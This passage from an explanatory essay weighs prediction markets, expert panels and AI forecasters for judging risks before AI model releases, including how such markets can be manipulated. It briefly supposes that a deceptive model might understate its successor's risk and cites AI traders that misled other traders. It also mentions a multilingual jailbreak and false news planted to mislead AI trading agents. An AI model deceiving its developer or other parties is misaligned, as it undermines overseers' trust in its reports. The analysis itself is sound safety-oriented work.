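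These replies are more convincing about terrorists than about cybercriminals, who usually want money. Someone able to damage an AI company can already bet against its shares, but share prices don't always react as expected. Anthropic's rose after its training delay, for example. An event contract, by contrast, pays a fixed amount if a specific event happens.

The profit still has to be worth the risk for an attacker. In the subsidised market described earlier, an honest analyst could expect to earn $10,000 for discovering that the chance of an attack was 10% instead of 4%. An attacker could stake about $194,000 to raise the price from $0.04 to $0.50. After a successful attack, the attacker would earn about $753,000 from the same subsidy, 75 times as much as the analyst. Limiting the sponsor's possible loss to $10,000 would limit what the attacker could take from the sponsor, but few analysts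 would then bother to investigate.

A group capable of a $100 million cyberattack might collect far more than $753,000 in ransom, so it would already have reason to commit the crime without the bet. Contracts on smaller incidents, such as those with a $1 million threshold, are a greater concern. If the subsidy stayed the same, the bet could pay almost as much for causing a small incident as for causing a large one.

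Traders have much less to gain from preventing an attack than from causing one when the market considers it unlikely. At a price of $0.04, someone who can guarantee the attack makes $0.96 on each Yes contract, while someone who can guarantee that it won't happen makes $0.04 on each No contract. A security firm would need to hold a very large number of No contracts to make paying for extra protection worthwhile.

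The idea of using bets to reward violence is older than the modern exchanges. Truthdig's *What Are the Chances* recounts that in 1995 Jim Bell, a former Intel engineer, proposed an anonymous fund that would pay whoever correctly "predicted" the death of a government official. Bell wanted the payments to encourage killings and had no interest in forecasts. The article compares his proposal to betting on Kalshi in 2026, when people bet $54 million on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office. After an American and Israeli strike killed him, an anonymous bettor collected $554,000. The bettor may have had inside information or been lucky, but the payout is not evidence that the bet caused the strike.

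The clearest recent sign of traders changing an outcome comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. Traders appear to have moved the price of Bitcoin itself, because a few seconds of buying or selling cost less than losing the bet.

A delay may be the easiest outcome for a trader to cause at an AI company. Suppose a manager who can postpone a launch buys 10,000 contracts at $0.10 each, and each contract pays $1 if the launch is delayed. Postponing the launch would earn the manager $9,000 in profit, while a week's delay could cost the company about $7.7 million, by the earlier rough estimate for OpenAI.

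## Safeguards and rival sources of forecasts

If each trader could stake at most $50, the manager would make $450 instead of $9,000 by postponing the launch. Stake limits are one of several safeguards that could make a market on AI releases safer, though few of them have been properly tested.

### Limits on who trades and how much

Position limits also restrain rich manipulators. If 50 traders each stake the same maximum, each holds 2% of the money. Under Smart and colleagues' formula, one trader can raise a correct price of 4% only to about 6%. It would take four traders acting together to push it past 10%.

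The limit also restricts the best-informed trader. Théo probably wouldn't have paid for a private poll to bet $50. The Iowa exchange's $500 cap may have helped its traders reverse the planned attempts to move prices, but nobody ran the same market without the cap for comparison.

Position limits fail if one person opens ten accounts, as Théo did. Identity checks let an exchange apply the limit to people instead of accounts. But they may scare off an employee who would give a warning only if they could stay anonymous. The identity data that US exchanges must collect from 2027 should show how well such checks work.

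A company could go further and open the market only to vetted staff and outside evaluators. This would exclude most rivals and criminals, and let participants trade on confidential test results without alerting the public. Losing the wider crowd may matter less than it seems. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes a study by Bossaerts and colleagues of real markets that used Hanson's logarithmic rule. Informed traders were a small minority, and markets that included them forecast better. However, a small group may share opinions and an interest in a launch. Outside evaluators reduce that risk only if they don't depend on the company for their next contract.

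Staff who bet against a launch also need protection from the managers responsible for it. An outside operator could know who each trader is and show managers only the price. In a small market, managers might still guess who traded. If the price doubled within half an hour of four people seeing a bad test result, managers could suspect those four. The operator could make guessing harder by processing all orders together once a day, but this would delay warnings. No published experiment seems to compare named and anonymous trading inside a company.

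### Limits on how people use the price

Averaging the price over several days reduces the effect of a brief attempt to push it up or down, provided other traders reverse the change quickly, as they did in Iowa but not on Manifold. Averaging also delays real warnings. If an analyst finds a flaw and the price rises from 4% to 12% and stays there, a seven-day average would take more than five days to pass 10%, and a 24-hour average would take 18 hours.

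Subsidies can attract traders to a thin market, and Empiricrafting notes that Polymarket already lets sponsors offer them. But the extra trading doesn't guarantee accuracy, and an insider or attacker could collect the money.

Delayed publication prevents criminals from reading the price and customers from reacting to it. Metaculus similarly kept professionals' forecasts private in a spring 2026 contest between ten professional forecasters and AI systems, so that the AI systems couldn't copy them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting a bad price or complaining when a company ignores a warning. Fixing the publication date in advance would at least let them complain later.

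### A price that can start a review but never cancel one

A company could adopt the rule that a high price starts a safety review, but a low price never cancels or shortens one. The company would still have to run every test it would have run without a market, so an executive couldn't cite a price of 2% as a reason to skip any. The rule removes most of the reward for pushing the price down, though a company might still do so to avoid the extra review.

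Rivals would have the opposite motive. If every review stopped the launch, a rival could delay it with a false alarm by holding the price up. By the earlier estimates, doing this for a week would cost the rival far less than a week's delay could cost OpenAI. The review should therefore run alongside the launch preparations, end by a fixed date, and delay the launch only if the reviewers find a problem. A false alarm would then cause only a few days of extra work for the reviewers.

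Repeated false alarms could still do harm, because people would stop taking alarms seriously. Suppose 5% of models have a serious flaw that the usual tests miss, and the market raises an alarm for 60% of these models and 10% of the others. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw is 24%. If rivals also set off an alarm before half of all launches, whether or not the model is flawed, that chance drops to 7%.

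If the number of reviews were limited, a rival could use them up with early false alarms, and a later, real warning would not trigger a review. Requiring new evidence for each further review would be better. Restricting the market to vetted traders would also help, since a rival would first need to recruit one of them. Nobody appears to have tested the one-sided rule in a real market.

### One release, from question to record

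Suppose a company plans to release Model M on 1 March. In early January, an outside operator, perhaps a university, writes a question with the company and an independent testing body. Empiricrafting lists four conditions for a workable contract: people can check the outcome, the source keeps measuring it the same way, it is hard for traders to influence, and enough people care about it to trade.

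The cyberattack contract drafted earlier would settle too late, so the operator chooses something closer:

> By 20 February, will the testing body confirm an attack that gets past Model M's safeguards in more than half of attempts?

The testing body tries its own attacks and any that others report. It runs these tests whatever the market price, so traders who give a correct warning get paid even if the company then delays the launch. Its testers may not trade, and engineers who could weaken the safeguards may not buy Yes. Anyone who finds a dangerous attack must report it before trading.

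The operator admits 40 employees and 20 outside evaluators. Each receives $500 to trade with and keeps whatever is left at the end, so careless bets cost them money. An automated market maker uses the logarithmic rule with *b* set at $5,000 and opens at 5%. The sponsor pays at most about $45,000, with $30,000 going to the traders and up to $15,000 covering market losses.

A review starts if the average price over 24 hours reaches 15%. A trader who spends the full $500 stake on Yes can raise the price from 5% to 14%, so nobody can start a review alone. Pushing the price down from 15% to 5% would take about $5,500, or the entire stakes of 11 traders. The release committee writes down its own estimate, say 4%, before it sees any prices.

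At 11 p.m. on 9 February, two traders spend everything they have on Yes, and the price jumps from 5% to 22%. The late hour looks suspicious, as it did on Intrade in 2008. The operator finds that both work for the same outside evaluator, asks each for a written explanation, and passes the explanations to the reviewers without names. Other traders sell during the next day and bring the price down to 17%, but the 24-hour average stays above 15%, so a review begins.

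The three reviewers are a safety researcher from another team, an outside evaluator who hasn't traded, and someone who reports directly to the board. They have five working days. Suppose the explanations describe an attack that splits a forbidden request across several languages. The two traders reported it to the safety team that afternoon, but the team classed it as minor. The reviewers try the attack and find that it works 70% of the time. The company's ordinary safety policy then determines whether the launch has to wait.

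Suppose instead that the traders can't explain their bets, and that their employer also works for a rival. The reviewers repeat the main tests, find nothing and close the review. The operator suspends both accounts, and the traders lose their stakes if the testing body finds no successful attack by 20 February. The testing body finishes its work even if the price falls to 1%.

Ninety days after the release, the operator publishes the question, the hourly prices, the committee's first estimate, the review's findings and the outcome, but leaves out the traders' names and any flaw that hasn't been fixed. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a partial model for this record. It shows forecasts by experts, a crowd and three AI systems side by side, with the AI systems' reasons, and readers can see which questions changed after the forecasts.

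Six such questions for each of 20 releases would give the company 120 results to compare with the prices. No AI company is publicly known to have tried such an arrangement. The committee also couldn't tell from forecasts about safeguards how much damage an attacker would do after getting past them.

### Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

A panel of experts could estimate that damage. In a structured panel, members write their estimates privately, read each other's reasons and then revise. A company can show them confidential evidence, and it gets an explanation along with the estimate. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, Google DeepMind has used superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, to predict risks from one of its models. Such a team costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, according to the essay.

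It isn't obvious whom to put on the panel. In 2022 a research group asked 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast risks to humanity, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

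*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the two groups also still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of discussion. A release committee that consulted a panel from each group might have to choose between two very different forecasts.

In a forecasting tournament, people submit probabilities separately and score points for accuracy, so a wealthy trader has no price to push. Suppose ten forecasters give estimates between 2% and 7%, with a median of 4.5%. If a manipulator joins and submits 99%, the median might rise only to 5%. But it would rise just as little if the 99% came from an honest forecaster who had discovered a working jailbreak. In a market, that person could keep buying until the price moved.

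Tournaments aren't necessarily cheaper than the market for Model M. A Metaculus employee, commenting on Empiricrafting's essay, said that Metaculus's tournament on AI and jobs had a $35,000 prize pool and also paid a team of professionals. Accurate forecasts may also go unused. According to Asterisk, Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, but they have had minimal effect on institutions.

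### Questions nobody can settle soon

Markets and ordinary tournaments can't reward forecasters until the outcome is known. Reciprocal scoring avoids this wait by splitting skilled forecasters into two groups and rewarding each member for how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. If the groups can't communicate, members can usually predict best by thinking hard about the question itself.

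Separating the groups makes it harder for everyone to profit by agreeing on a wrong answer, as they could with Ford's later car-feature contracts, where this was the main weakness. But if both groups believe the same misleading safety report, they will still reward each other for the same mistake.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using private information. Suppose a forecaster has seen test results that put the chance of a disaster at 20%, but expects the other group, which hasn't seen them, to say 3%. The forecaster earns the most by also saying 3%. A company that used this method for a release decision would therefore have to give both groups the same confidential evidence.

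### How good AI forecasters were in 2026

AI forecasters are much cheaper than panels. Astral Codex Ten used one to estimate the chance that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. The run drew on 212 sources, took five minutes, cost $8 and produced an estimate of 7%. A second AI system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%.

In the latest large comparison, ten professional forecasters narrowly beat a team of the ten best AI systems, by an average of 0.26 points a question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That lead is far too small to rule out luck (*p* = 0.935). On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the AI team would have given to an outcome the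 professionals put at 50%.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals | AI equivalent of a professional's 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The spring comparison used 99 questions on subjects from petrol prices to whether OpenAI would file for a share sale. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI system led that season's public Metaculus Cup on 20 August, with 661 points to the best human's 621.

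The benchmark ForecastBench gave a similar result in July. Its organisers found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). By August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on those questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50.

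The superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems answered newer questions. Good Judgment objected to this comparison in *Not So Fast*, though it has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts. The organisers also warned that the statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Both groups had also seen the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who copied the displayed price would score 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The organisers' own AI models scored a median of 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't. If somebody manipulates a price, an AI forecaster that relies on it will repeat much of the error. A release committee that wants an independent check should hide the price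 from the AI.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight AI models on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The models could search only material published before that date and could not access prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions where their forecasts could be compared with Polymarket's price at the time, six models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it, on the same kind of scale as ForecastBench. Without search, all eight did worse than the market.

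The agents made some mistakes that would matter before a model release. Several gave more weight to a rumoured launch date than to a newer official statement. When published forecasts all erred in the same direction, as they did for one film's opening weekend, searching only gave the agents more forecasts with the same error. With or without search, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of the questions.

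A committee can use a market and an AI forecaster together. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone.

### Asking a model about its successor

A developer's best forecaster may be its own latest model, which could read confidential test results without anyone sending them outside the company. The model's skill at forecasting public questions would be weak evidence that it could estimate the next model's dangers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points, and GPT-6 Astra's by about six. Those averages cover all kinds of questions, so the errors may be smaller for probabilities near zero. But even a three-point error would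 make a 1% risk look like a 4% one.

The two models might also share blind spots. If a mistake in training taught both to overlook the same kind of attack, the older model could miss it when assessing the newer one. Asking it many times would help little. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of one model make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then *N* copies are worth about

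*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. They found a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 forecasters. Across different model families, the correlation fell to 0.40, which made ten forecasters worth about 2.2. A developer could get more independent opinions from competitors' models, but it would have to let them read its secrets.

A deceptive model might also understate the risk of a successor that resembles it. In Galanis' experiment, AI traders held back information in their public messages and sometimes misled other traders about what they knew. They were competing for profit, so this doesn't show that a model would mislead its developer. An executive could also cheat by asking the question in 20 ways and showing the committee only the lowest estimate, unless the company had fixed the wording and the model in advance.

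A developer could check its model's judgement by asking it to predict its successor's test results before anyone runs the tests. That could produce hundreds of scored forecasts over several releases. A good record would justify some trust in the model's next forecast of a test result, but much less in its estimate of the risk of a rare attack.

### AI traders in thin markets

Cheap AI research could make it profitable to correct prices in small markets. In the market for Model M, suppose the true chance is 4% and somebody has pushed the price to 10%. A trader who moves it back to 4% can expect to earn about $127, enough to cover an $8 AI search but not a $10,000 investigation. One company's founder told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and had since taken most of the easy profits there.

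Searching the web won't reveal a secret test result, however, so AI traders would also have to learn from other people's trades. Galanis tested this in 4,076 small markets. Three AI traders each received part of the evidence, and together the parts revealed the right answer. In the two easier kinds of puzzle, the typical final price gave the right answer a probability close to 100%. The figure was 73% in the third kind and 50%, no better than chance, in the hardest. Newer models tested in April 2026 did better on the first three kinds but not on the hardest, though more capable models may since have done better on it. The starting price affected the result only in the hardest kind, which suggests that manipulators would have most influence where traders find the evidence hard to combine.

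Adding more AI traders won't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, accuracy stayed about the same as the number of copies of a model rose from five to 40. They mainly used a small, older model on trivia questions about common misconceptions, which may exaggerate how often the copies agree. But in Wilson's tournament, a team of all 274 AI forecasters scored 12.08 points below the professionals, while a team of the best ten scored 0.26 points below them.

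A manipulator could also plant false news for AI traders to read. Such reports can mislead AI agents that trade shares, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). If most traders in a thin market used the same model, a manipulator could test invented stories on a private copy until one misled it, then publish that story and let the other traders move the price. Begin and colleagues suggest that exchanges consider disclosing which models their traders use. That would help a release committee judge how many independent opinions a price reflected, but a public list would also show manipulators which model to test their stories on.
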